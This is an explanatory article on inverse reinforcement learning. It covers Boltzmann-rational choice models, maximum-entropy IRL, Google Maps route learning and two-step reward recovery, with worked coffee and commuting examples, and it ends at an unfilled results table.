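# Inferring human objectives from generative models of the policy

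## How a model of behaviour can reveal an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores each situation and action, and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL instead infers the reward function from recorded behaviour. Engineers have applied it to robots and self-driving cars, partly because writing human preferences down by hand is often infeasible, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists have a parallel tradition of estimating people's preferences from their choices over time, which Rawat and Rust (2026) survey in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

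Observing behaviour is not enough to identify a person's objective, though. Someone who takes the stairs every day may enjoy the exercise, or may believe that the lift is broken. To choose between these explanations, an observer needs some account of how desires lead to actions, and observers with different accounts can infer different objectives from the same behaviour.

### States, actions, rewards and planners

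Most work on IRL describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). Take an office worker who gets up from her desk each morning for a hot drink. Her MDP has four parts:

- a set of states, such as being at the desk, at the coffee machine or at the kettle;
- a set of actions, such as walking to the machine or pressing the button;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action (the button produces coffee 95 times in 100, say, and an error light otherwise);
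- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that lie further off. With γ = 0.9, a cup two steps away counts for 0.81 of a cup in hand.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how she got there.

The reward function $R(s,a)$ scores each action $a$ in each state $s$ and is the formal stand-in for her objective. Her policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards discounted:

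$$V^{\pi}(s) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The planner is the process that turns her reward (what she wants) into her policy (what she does). A perfect planner would always return a policy of the highest possible value. Her planner may fall short of this, for example if she forgets that the machine broke yesterday or follows whichever colleague got up first.

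### The inverse problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment (quoted in Ramachandran and Amir, 2007, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Control theorists had worked on essentially the same problem since Rudolf Kalman's 1964 paper, under the name inverse optimal control.

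The first algorithms in machine learning came from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They posed the problem for optimal behaviour: given a policy that is the best one for some reward function, find the reward function. Suppose, to keep the notation short, that the best action in every state carries the label $a_1$. Ng and Russell proved that this policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

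$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, and $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires that taking $a_1$ for one step lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Many reward functions satisfy this condition, including the one that is zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell chose among them by preferring small rewards and a wide gap between the best action and the next best.

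Inferring an objective can be more useful than copying behaviour because the objective can still apply when circumstances change. Ng and Russell, quoted in Alexander's *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018), called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has hardly varied, so the historical record offers little guide to how Danes would behave under a low one. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish buyers want from cars, then computed how the market would settle under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide. The forecast is only as good as the estimated preferences, but a summary of past purchases could not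 have produced it.

A system that infers a person's objective might also achieve it better than she does. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, and notes that following a user's demonstrations typically does not lead to strongly superhuman performance. If the office worker always reaches the coffee machine by the long corridor, a copy of her policy takes the long corridor too. A system that knew she wanted coffee could look for a shortcut. But it would first have to conclude that she takes the detour by oversight rather than because she likes the corridor, and her behaviour alone is the same in both cases.

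Imitation learning, in the narrow sense of fitting a policy to behaviour, avoids that difficulty because it involves no reward. The learner collects pairs of states and actions and fits a function from states to actions, as it would with any labelled data. Rawat and Rust point out that this doesn't require assuming the actions were optimal. (Bajgar and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include methods that infer a reward in order to find a policy.) But the fitted function gives no information about states unlike those in the data, or about which of the recorded actions the person would want to take back.

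### Running the model backwards

Ng and Russell's condition is all or nothing. A single slip by the office worker would rule out the true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir replaced it with probabilities, which let the observer treat each action as a piece of evidence. Their method needs a generative model of the policy, meaning a probabilistic account of how a reward function and a planner together produce the behaviour on record. It has two ingredients. The prior $P(R)$ states how plausible each reward function is before anyone has seen any behaviour. The likelihood $P(D \mid R, \text{planner})$ states how probable the observed behaviour $D$ would be if $R$ were the person's reward function and the planner worked as assumed. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the plausibility of each reward function after the observations:

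$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R, \text{planner})\; P(R)}{P(D)}$$

The related method of maximum likelihood drops the prior and picks the reward function under which the behaviour was most probable.

Priors can carry information about the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, a prior that peaks at zero when most states probably do not matter, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the scale when a few states are goals and the rest are not. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm, given an optimal and fully known policy, returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which peaks at zero, so the algorithm's preference for small rewards acts as a prior.

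Bayesian IRL expresses its assumptions about the person in the likelihood. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the method can use any model of the person whose behaviour it observes, and that each model yields a different likelihood function. Ramachandran and Amir made the substantial assumptions that the person is trying to maximise total reward, does not experiment, and follows a policy that stays the same over time.

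### The Boltzmann rule and three cups of coffee

By far the most common likelihood is Boltzmann rationality. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. For a single choice among options, the probability of picking option $a$ is

$$P(a \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly value governs choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always picking the best option. (When a choice has consequences further on, its long-run value takes the place of the immediate reward.)

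Suppose an observer thinks the office worker values either coffee 1 unit more than tea or tea 1 unit more than coffee. With β = 1, she picks coffee with probability $e/(e+1)$, about 73%, under the first hypothesis and about 27% under the second. The ratio of these probabilities is $e$, so each cup of coffee multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by about 2.7. Three coffees in a row multiply the odds by $e^3$, about 20, so an observer who began with even odds is now 95% confident that she prefers coffee. The observer can't determine β from these three choices. With β = 2, the same choices multiply the odds by $e^6$, about 403, because each choice is stronger evidence when she errs less often.

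One argument for using an exponential goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, and Pitis restates it. It assumes that the ratio of the probabilities of any two options depends only on the difference between their values, through some function ψ, and that better options are more likely. With three options, say coffee, tea and juice, the ratio of coffee to tea times the ratio of tea to juice must equal the ratio of coffee to juice. So $\psi(d_1)\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$, and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials, $\psi(d) = e^{\beta d}$. The argument fails with only two options, where many other rules would meet the same assumptions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a different justification. It assumes only that a person's average reward falls short of the best available by some fixed amount, and it picks the distribution with maximum entropy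 because that adds no further assumption. The result is again the Boltzmann rule, with a small shortfall corresponding to a large β.

A third way to derive the formula gives it a different meaning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models, in which people do choose what they value most, but their values vary randomly from one occasion to the next. If this variation follows an extreme-value distribution, the formula above gives the choice probabilities, as Rawat and Rust show for the economic models. The same data and formula are therefore consistent with her having made tea on Tuesday by mistake, as on the first reading, or because she wanted tea that day.

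Luce's requirement also fails in a well-known way when options are duplicated. *LESS is More* (2020) describes this duplicates problem, in which adding a copy of an existing option distorts the probabilities. Under the coffee hypothesis with β = 1, adding a second, identical coffee machine raises the predicted share of coffee from 73% to 84%, though her tastes and the drinks haven't changed. Three coffees then multiply the odds by only about 8, instead of 20.

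### Suppose the machine was merely nearer

The calculation so far has assumed that the two drinks differ only in taste. But the kettle might be at the far end of the building, so that walking to it lowers her reward by 2 units. If she prefers coffee, the machine then gives her 3 units more reward than the kettle, and she uses it about 95% of the time. If she prefers tea, the machine still gives her 1 unit more, and she uses it 73% of the time. Seeing her choose coffee three times therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers it by about 2.2. An observer who left the walk out of the model would be 95% confident that she prefers coffee, when the evidence supports only 69%.

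Or perhaps she just takes whatever is closest. Then the coffees are equally probable under both hypotheses, and the observer has learned nothing about her tastes. The table of human types in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* also includes an "anti-rational" person, whose β is negative and who is therefore more likely to choose worse options. With β = −1, the same three cups favour the *tea* hypothesis by 20 to 1. Few people choose drinks that way, but the observer has to rule it out using prior beliefs about people, because the cups are no evidence either way.

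Lowering β, which treats a person with unmodelled quirks as simply noisier, only slows the error down. With β = 0.1, thirty coffees shift the inference as far as three did before, and an office worker soon drinks thirty. Random slips average out over many observations, but a habit of going to the nearest machine is systematic suboptimality, a departure from the best action that repeats in a pattern, so more data make the wrong conclusion firmer. The same weakness appears in the training of language models on human judgements, where, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

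### Predicting actions and recovering the reward

A model of a person can predict what she will do without recovering what she wants. In the kitchen with the distant kettle, one observer might think she strongly prefers coffee, while another thinks she habitually takes the nearest drink. Both will predict coffee tomorrow, and both will probably be right. Accurate predictions can't show which explanation is correct until the layout changes. If the kettle and the coffee machine swap places, the first observer still expects coffee, but the second expects tea.

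The gap can also arise outside toy examples. Rawat and Rust warn that an estimated reward can fit observed choices perfectly, yet differ from the true one and mispredict behaviour in a changed environment. This may not matter for some purposes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm yields a policy that performs close to the expert's by the expert's own reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. That is enough for someone who wants a helicopter to fly as the pilot flies it, but not for someone who wants to know what the pilot cares about.

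A model that predicts behaviour inaccurately can still reveal the correct preference. An observer who assumes β = 1 for a worker whose β is really 2 will predict that she chooses coffee 73% of the time, when the true figure is 88%, but will still correctly conclude that she prefers coffee. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) argues that if a model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, inferring the correct reward from behaviour alone will be impossible. This seems right as a warning, but it is too strong as a strict rule because the effect depends on the kind of error. A wrong noise level often does little harm to the inferred ranking of options, while mistaking a habit for a taste can reverse it.

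The two tests also require different evidence. To check predictions, a researcher sets aside some of the recorded choices and measures how accurately the model predicts them, which works with real people. To check recovery, the researcher needs the true reward, which is usually available only for simulated agents. Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and known rewards, and simulated two kinds of imperfect agent in them: one that had stopped learning just short of the best policy, and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. They then measured how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones and, separately, how much value a policy computed from the inferred rewards would lose. Their method beat Ng and Russell's on both measures. However, the agents' failings were mild, and researchers have no known reward to check against for an office worker,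 who might not be able to say herself whether she went for the coffee or the walk.

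## Route choice in Google Maps: people as noisy maximisers

A driver crossing a city makes a choice at every junction, and an early turn can close off a good road several minutes later. The Boltzmann rule for a single choice, such as coffee or tea, has to stretch to cover sequences like this. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions such as the route from home to work. If $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$, the total reward collected along it, then

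$$P(\tau \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}$$

In this model, routes with the same return are equally probable, and a route whose return is one unit lower than another's is $e^{\beta}$ times less probable. Google has since fitted a model derived from it to 110 million trips.

Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula by resolving an ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's method. Abbeel and Ng described behaviour by its features, such as a route's duration and number of turns, and looked for a policy whose average features matched the expert's. Many policies can match those averages, so Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to choose the most spread-out distribution over routes that does. Any other matching distribution would favour some routes without a basis in the features. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(\tau) = \theta^\top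 f(\tau)$, this distribution is the exponential one above.

### Fitting the costs of three routes

Suppose 100 commuters make the same journey and can choose among three routes.

| Route | Minutes | Turns | Commuters who took it | Predicted share if only minutes matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High street | 10 | 3 | 30 | 70.5% |
| Ring road | 11 | 1 | 60 | 25.9% |
| Motorway | 13 | 0 | 10 | 3.5% |

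The last column comes from a first guess, with β = 1, that a minute costs 1 unit of reward and a turn costs nothing. To improve the guess, the observer climbs the slope of the log-likelihood, which has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta \log L = \bar f_{\text{observed}} - E_\theta[f]$$

It is the average features of the observed trips minus the average features the model expects. Under the first guess the model expects 2.4 turns per trip, but the commuters averaged 1.5, so the first step raises the cost of a turn. Repeating the comparison for both features brings the averages into agreement at 1.43 units per minute and 1.06 per turn. The predicted shares are then 30%, 60% and 10%, and the ratio of the two costs implies that these commuters would drive about 45 seconds longer to avoid a turn. (The fit is perfect only because there are so few routes. In a real city the routes far outnumber the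 features.)

Only the product of β and the weights affects the predictions. Setting β = 2 would halve the weights inferred from the same trips and leave the 45 seconds unchanged.

### The soft Bellman equations

Nobody can list every route through a city, because their number grows exponentially with length. The alternative is to work backwards from the destination, one junction at a time, using the soft Bellman equations:

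$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and carrying on from there. $V(s)$ is a "soft" maximum of the $Q$ values. It lies a little above the largest $Q$ value, which the ordinary Bellman equation would use, and approaches it as β grows. The third line is the maximum-entropy policy, which the backward pass produces. A forward pass then simulates drivers following this policy from the origin and counts the features they collect, which gives the expected averages for the fitting step.

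The soft maximum affects the predicted traffic where roads branch. Suppose three routes each have a return of −10, and at the first junction the left road leads to a later fork between two of them, while the right road is the third. With β = 1, the left road has a value of −10 + log 2, or about −9.3, so two thirds of drivers go left and each route gets a third of the traffic. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method scores an action by the best return still available after it, so both roads score −10, and the right-hand route gets half the traffic while the others get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues used an example of this kind to object that equally good routes should not differ in probability because of where they fork, and that under the Bayesian method the split would be different on the return journey. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the driver plans as though she will choose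 perfectly from the next junction on, whereas in the maximum-entropy model her plan allows for her own later randomness.

However, the log 2 bonus is a drawback when routes are nearly identical. If the two left-hand routes differed only in which side of a small park they passed, the model would still predict that two thirds of drivers go left. This is the same duplicates problem as in the second coffee machine example, and road networks contain many such routes.

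Randomness in the world, rather than in the driver's choices, caused a different difficulty. The 2008 method handled it with an approximation that averages the exponentials of returns. With β = 1, a gamble with even chances of 0 and −10 counts as about −0.7, though its average is −5. Rawat and Rust describe this as a risk-seeking bias, which a later version, maximum causal entropy, removes. The equations above come from the later version. The two versions coincide on a road map, where each turn leads where the map shows.

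Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described roads with 22 features, fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. On average, the method's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route driven, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that always picked the fastest road. Rawat and Rust overstate this result when they summarise it as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths, because the prediction matched at least 90% of the distance in only 53% of trips.

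### The same equations without mistakes

Economists had arrived at these equations two decades earlier without assuming that people make mistakes. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each bus's engine. Replacing an engine early wastes money, while waiting means higher running costs as the mileage climbs. Rust hypothesised that Zurcher decided optimally, using both what was in the records and information missing from them, such as an odd noise a mechanic might have mentioned.

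The general model, known as dynamic discrete choice, extends random-utility models to sequences. The person's reward for an action is $R(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where only she knows $\varepsilon(a)$, and she always takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. If the hidden terms are independent extreme-value draws with scale σ, averaging over them gives exactly the soft Bellman equations, with σ = 1/β. The soft maximum turns out to be the expected value of the best option when every option carries a hidden bonus or penalty. To fit the model, Rust used a "nested fixed point" algorithm. An inner loop solves the equations for a trial reward, and an outer loop adjusts the reward to make the recorded decisions more probable. (Other economists avoid most of the inner loop by estimating the policy first.)

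As with the office worker's tea on Tuesday, the choices alone don't show whether people made mistakes or had hidden reasons, but the difference affects what would help them. Suppose the city persuades all 100 commuters to take the ring road, which has the highest return of the three routes. If the 40 who used other routes were making mistakes, the average commuter gains the equivalent of 16 seconds. If they had hidden reasons, such as a child to drop off near the high street, the average commuter loses the equivalent of 22 seconds. Both figures come from the same fitted weights. The gain is the average shortfall of the routes people took, compared with the ring road, and the loss is the gap between the soft maximum and the ring road's return.

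The economists Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of her own policy. They point to a third interpretation, by Matějka and McKay, in which learning about the options takes effort and people stop before they are sure which is best. The choice probabilities again take the exponential form, though the result covers a single choice and not a sequence. On this interpretation, the commuter on the high street may have chosen a slower route without making a mistake, because checking the traffic would have taken more effort than the time saved was worth.

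### How Google fitted the world's roads

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, treated the road network as an MDP with about 200 million states, one for each road segment. An action is a turn onto the next segment. Each segment adds a cost until the trip ends at the destination. The data were de-identified trips that people made over two weeks using the app's navigation. After dropping trips with loops, poor GPS or unusual length, the researchers trained on 110 million routes and tested on 10 million from other dates. The average car trip was 9.7 km long, took 13 minutes and crossed about 100 segments.

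The cost of a segment has two learned parts. A neural network computes the first from features such as predicted travel time, surface, speed limit and road type. The second is a separate parameter for each segment, and these make up nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters. Both parts start from Google's hand-tuned costs, which were predicted travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

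The researchers had a practical reason to learn a reward rather than a policy. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a policy has to cover every combination of junction and destination. A reward needs only one value per road segment. Google can calculate these values in advance, store them and answer each request with an ordinary search for the route with the highest total reward.

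Solving the soft equations over such a network is slow, and the solution may not exist. The formula gives some probability to every route, including routes that circle the block. If each junction offers three ways on, each extra step triples the number of routes, so each route's probability must fall by more than a factor of three or the total is infinite. With β = 1, the penalty for each step must therefore be more than log 3, about 1.1. Barnes and colleagues proved a general version of this condition and saw training become unstable when penalties came close to zero.

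They therefore combined the soft equations with a conventional route planner. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths, first calculates the best route to the destination from every segment. The method then applies the soft Bellman equation H times, starting from the values of these routes. The modelled driver chooses noisily for H segments and follows the best route after that. With H = 0 the driver is a perfect planner, with H = 1 the model reduces to Ramachandran and Amir's, and with no limit on H it becomes maximum-entropy IRL. In nine test cities, H = 10 gave the most accurate predictions, and training was 70% faster than with maximum-entropy IRL.

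A horizon of ten limits how far ahead the driver considers alternatives to the cheapest route, but costs beyond it still count in full. Barnes and colleagues suggest that this may be closer to how people plan, comparing all the paths nearby and approximating the rest. The evidence for this is weak. With the full reward model, the receding-horizon method predicted 50.3% of car routes in the test cities exactly, against 50.1% for maximum entropy and 49.9% for the Bayesian method. The lead over maximum entropy had a p-value of 0.051. The choice of reward model made a much larger difference. With a simple linear reward, the receding-horizon method predicted only 45.5% of routes exactly.

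### Better predictions, or knowledge of what drivers want?

The Google researchers measured route quality by agreement with drivers. Their main measure is the share of trips on which the best route under the learned reward function is exactly the route driven. For cars worldwide, it rose from 42.8% with the hand-tuned reward function to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The average overlap between the two routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. The 24% gain for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers was measured only in the test cities, although Rawat and Rust, writing in August 2026, report a 16–24% improvement in global route quality. They know of no larger published application of IRL in the real world.

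These results measure how well the model predicts routes. Nobody asked the drivers whether they preferred the new routes, and the people in the data could see the app's directions. Someone may follow the suggested route more because she trusts the app than because she prefers those roads, but the model would treat her choice as a preference for the route.

Some of the learned costs compensate for errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, so the hand-tuned costs sent people on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the gated road anyway, and training gave that segment a large bonus. In Spokane, the map showed a stretch of road as drivable when posts blocked it, and training gave it a heavy penalty. Taken literally, the learned reward would mean that drivers especially like the Nottingham road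 and dislike the Spokane one. The recommendations still improve because these false preferences offset the map errors. If the city removed the posts in Spokane, the penalty would keep steering people away from a usable road until Google retrained the model.

Such corrections accumulate in the free number for each segment, and these numbers produced much of the gain. In the test cities, the hand-tuned costs predicted 42.7% of car routes, a neural network working from road features predicted 46.3%, and the network with the free numbers added predicted 50.3%. A free number may reflect a real attraction, such as a view over a river, as easily as an error in the map. But it carries no information about any other road, so it can't help predict what drivers would do on a new one. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after the data is carefully cleaned, the model will learn some rewards that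 don't reflect what users want.

Still, the result is more than a summary of past trips. One set of costs predicted journeys on new dates and applied to every destination within its region, which would be unlikely if the costs were unrelated to how drivers trade time against other things. The study is good evidence that the noisy-maximiser model can improve route recommendations, but much weaker evidence about why drivers choose their routes. To learn that, the researchers would have needed to see how drivers responded to a change, such as a new bridge or a toll.

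### Reading comparisons, corrections and the off switch

We can use the same rule to interpret behaviour very unlike a demonstration. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* models such behaviour with a set of options the person could have chosen and a "grounding" that maps each option to a trajectory for the robot. The probability of a choice then depends exponentially on the reward of its trajectory, as before.

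In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on show:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}}$$

When someone pushes a robot arm off its path, her options are all the pushes she could have given, and the grounding of a push is the original path bent smoothly through the new point. When she switches the robot off, her options are to do so or to do nothing. Switching it off is evidence that she prefers the robot standing still from then on to it finishing what it was doing. For a demonstration, the options are all possible trajectories, which recovers Ziebart's formula.

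The method depends on correctly identifying the options the person chose from, and the observer has to guess these in every case except comparisons. For example, a robot could obey an instruction to stay out of the water by not moving at all. A robot that considers what else the person could have said will infer that she would have asked it to stay still if she had wanted that.

A robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, each with its own β. In the paper's experiments, demonstrations were the most informative early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

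The comparison formula is also the usual preference model in training language models on human feedback, with answers in place of trajectories. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A reward model learns scores that make the raters' choices probable, and the language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers. If eight out of ten raters prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted gap between the scores, with β = 1, is log 4, or about 1.4. The gap is the same whether the two who chose B misread the answers or wanted something different. As with the commuters, these explanations call for different responses. A developer would want to train the model to disregard misreadings, but overriding a real difference in preferences means giving some users worse answers by their own standards.

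### Independent errors, known roads and one β

The noisy-maximiser model assumes that the random part of each choice is independent of the others. But a driver's fear of bridges recurs every morning, like the office worker's habit of using the nearest machine. Rawat and Rust say that economists adopted independence largely to keep the computation manageable. Methods that let hidden factors persist take much more computation. They also need several choices by the same person, and Google had removed people's identities from its trip data. Barnes and colleagues suggest personalised rewards as a possible next step.

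The observer must also assume that people's beliefs about what follows from each action match the true probabilities, which economists call "rational expectations". Google's model used fixed travel-time predictions based on past traffic, so a driver who wrongly expected a jam on the ring road would look like someone who dislikes ring roads. Some newer methods learn directly from recorded transitions and never estimate these probabilities, but Rawat and Rust warn that they still rely on the same assumption. An observer who already knows the reward can instead infer the person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, which let them estimate what the servers believed about their chances with each kind of serve.

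Finally, a single β describes everyone everywhere. Google did not estimate it from drivers' behaviour. The researchers tried a few values of the equivalent setting, called the temperature, in the test cities and fixed it for the worldwide model. Yet a driver may choose almost perfectly near home and almost at random in a strange city, and a wrong β can distort the inferred reward. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposed letting β vary with the state:

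$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{s \in \tau} \beta(s)\, R(s)\Big)$$

This is hard because β(s) and R(s) appear in the formula only as a product, so halving one and doubling the other leaves every prediction unchanged. The model therefore cannot distinguish indifference between roads that hardly matter from carelessness about roads that matter a great deal. Lerner proposes observing several people who share a goal but differ in skill, and treating what they have in common as the reward. This appeared to recover the right parameters from artificial agents in a small simulated grid world, but Lerner did not carry out most of the planned experiments, including those on human players.

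## Estimating the policy first and computing the reward from it

The methods described so far compute a policy from a trial reward, and solve the soft Bellman equations again each time they adjust the reward. A two-step approach instead fits the policy to the recorded choices first, as imitation learning does, and then uses algebra to compute the reward from the policy. This usually takes less computation, and the algebra also shows exactly what behaviour cannot determine about the reward.

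### Inverting the soft Bellman equations

Taking the logarithm of the policy in the soft Bellman equations gives

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

But $Q(s,a)$ is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives the inversion formula:

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, E[V(s') \mid s,a]$$

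If the office worker makes only one choice, picking coffee with probability 80% and tea with probability 20%, and β = 1, then coffee has a reward of log 0.8 + V and tea has log 0.2 + V. The difference is log 4, or about 1.39, whatever V is. So her choices show how much more she values coffee than tea, but not whether she enjoys either.

V matters more when choices affect later states. An observer can estimate π from behaviour but not V, and any function V gives a reward consistent with π. If the observer picks V arbitrarily and computes R from the formula, the Q values are $V(s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Their soft maximum is V(s) plus $\frac{1}{\beta}$ times the log of the summed probabilities. The probabilities sum to one, so that log is zero and the soft maximum is V(s). The arbitrary V is therefore the correct value function for the computed R, and the policy that R implies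 is exactly π.

Suppose the left corridor from the office worker's desk leads to the coffee machine and the right corridor leads to the kettle. She goes left 80% of the time and drinks what she finds there. With β = 1 and no discounting, both of these reward functions explain her behaviour:

| Action | Reward if she prefers coffee | Reward with V = 0 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walk left | 0 | −0.22 |
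| Walk right | 0 | −1.61 |
| Drink coffee | 1.39 | 0 |
| Drink tea | 0 | 0 |

In the second column the reward is log π, which expresses a preference for the left corridor but none between drinks. In both columns, the trip to the left is worth 1.39 more than the trip to the right. But if one of her colleagues swaps the machine and the kettle, the first reward function predicts that she will go right 80% of the time, and the second predicts that she will keep going left.

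Ng, Harada and Russell studied such changes to a reward in 1999, under the name potential-based shaping. Adding $c(s) - \gamma E[c(s')]$ to the reward, where $c$ is any function of the state, turns one explanation into another. Along a path, each addition cancels against the next, leaving only the value of $c$ at the starting point, which her actions don't affect.

The ambiguity is therefore harmless for some purposes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all these reward functions give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. Even log π is enough to compare policies in the existing office, but not to plan a new office.

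### Fixing one reward in each state

V has one unknown value per state, so one additional fact per state is enough to determine the reward. Economists usually supply it by assumption. They choose an "anchor" action $a_0$, such as doing nothing, and set its reward to zero in every state. The inversion formula then becomes an equation for V:

$$V(s) = \gamma\, E[V(s') \mid s,a_0] - \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a_0 \mid s)$$

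This is one linear equation per state, and together they have a single solution when γ is below 1.

Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". An observer who sets the rewards of the right corridor and both drinks to zero will conclude that the office worker gets 1.39 units of reward from walking down the left corridor. If she wants coffee, this conclusion is wrong, even though it fits her behaviour perfectly.

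Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced the two-step approach to econometrics in 1993. For the bus engines, their first step would record how often the superintendent replaced an engine at each mileage. If he did so in 2 months out of 100 at some mileage, keeping the engine was worth log 49, or about 3.9 units, more than replacing it (with β = 1). This is a difference in Q values, so it includes both present and future costs.

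Rawat and Rust explain that in the second step, if the reward is a weighted sum of K features, the economist solves K + 1 sets of linear equations once. K of them give the total of each feature that the observed policy will accumulate after each action, and the last accounts for the hidden rewards. The economist then finds the weights that make the recorded decisions most probable, without solving any more equations.

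Errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the reward. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) dealt with this by alternately using the estimated reward to improve the policy and the improved policy to re-estimate the reward. If this procedure converges, it gives the same estimate as maximising the likelihood of the choices directly.

### A classifier and a few regressions

With millions of states, or continuous ones, neither frequency tables nor exact linear equations are practical. The 2025 paper's method, GenPQR, replaces both with standard machine-learning tools. It also allows a more general normalisation than an anchor action. The user picks reference probabilities μ(a|s) and a number g(s) for each state, and assumes that the average reward under μ equals g(s). Putting all the probability on one action recovers the anchor, while spreading it evenly fixes the average reward across actions.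 With β = 1, the algorithm is:

1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, $\hat u(s,a)$.
2. Start with $\hat Q = 0$. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, compute the target $y = \hat u(s,a) - g(s) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\, \hat Q(s',a')$. Fit a regression that predicts $y$ from $s$ and $a$, use it as the new $\hat Q$, and repeat.
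3. Compute the reward as $\hat R(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, \hat Q(s,a') + g(s)$.

This $\hat Q$ is used to find V, which equals minus the average of $\hat Q$ under μ. It is not the person's own Q function. The regressions use the observed next states, so they don't require a model of the transition probabilities.

The paper proves that exactly one reward function both satisfies the normalisation and explains the policy. It also bounds the error in the estimated reward by a weighted sum of the errors from the two stages. The weight on the classifier's error grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is looser for people who plan far ahead. It is also looser when some actions are very rare. If someone takes one action once in 1,000 occasions and another once in 10,000, the actions' log-probabilities differ by log 10, or about 2.3, but it takes thousands of observations to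 tell the two rates apart.

The experiments used simulated agents with known rewards. In one comparison, with five actions and 1,000 training trajectories, several methods started from the same estimate of the policy:

| How the method obtained the reward | Mean squared error | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
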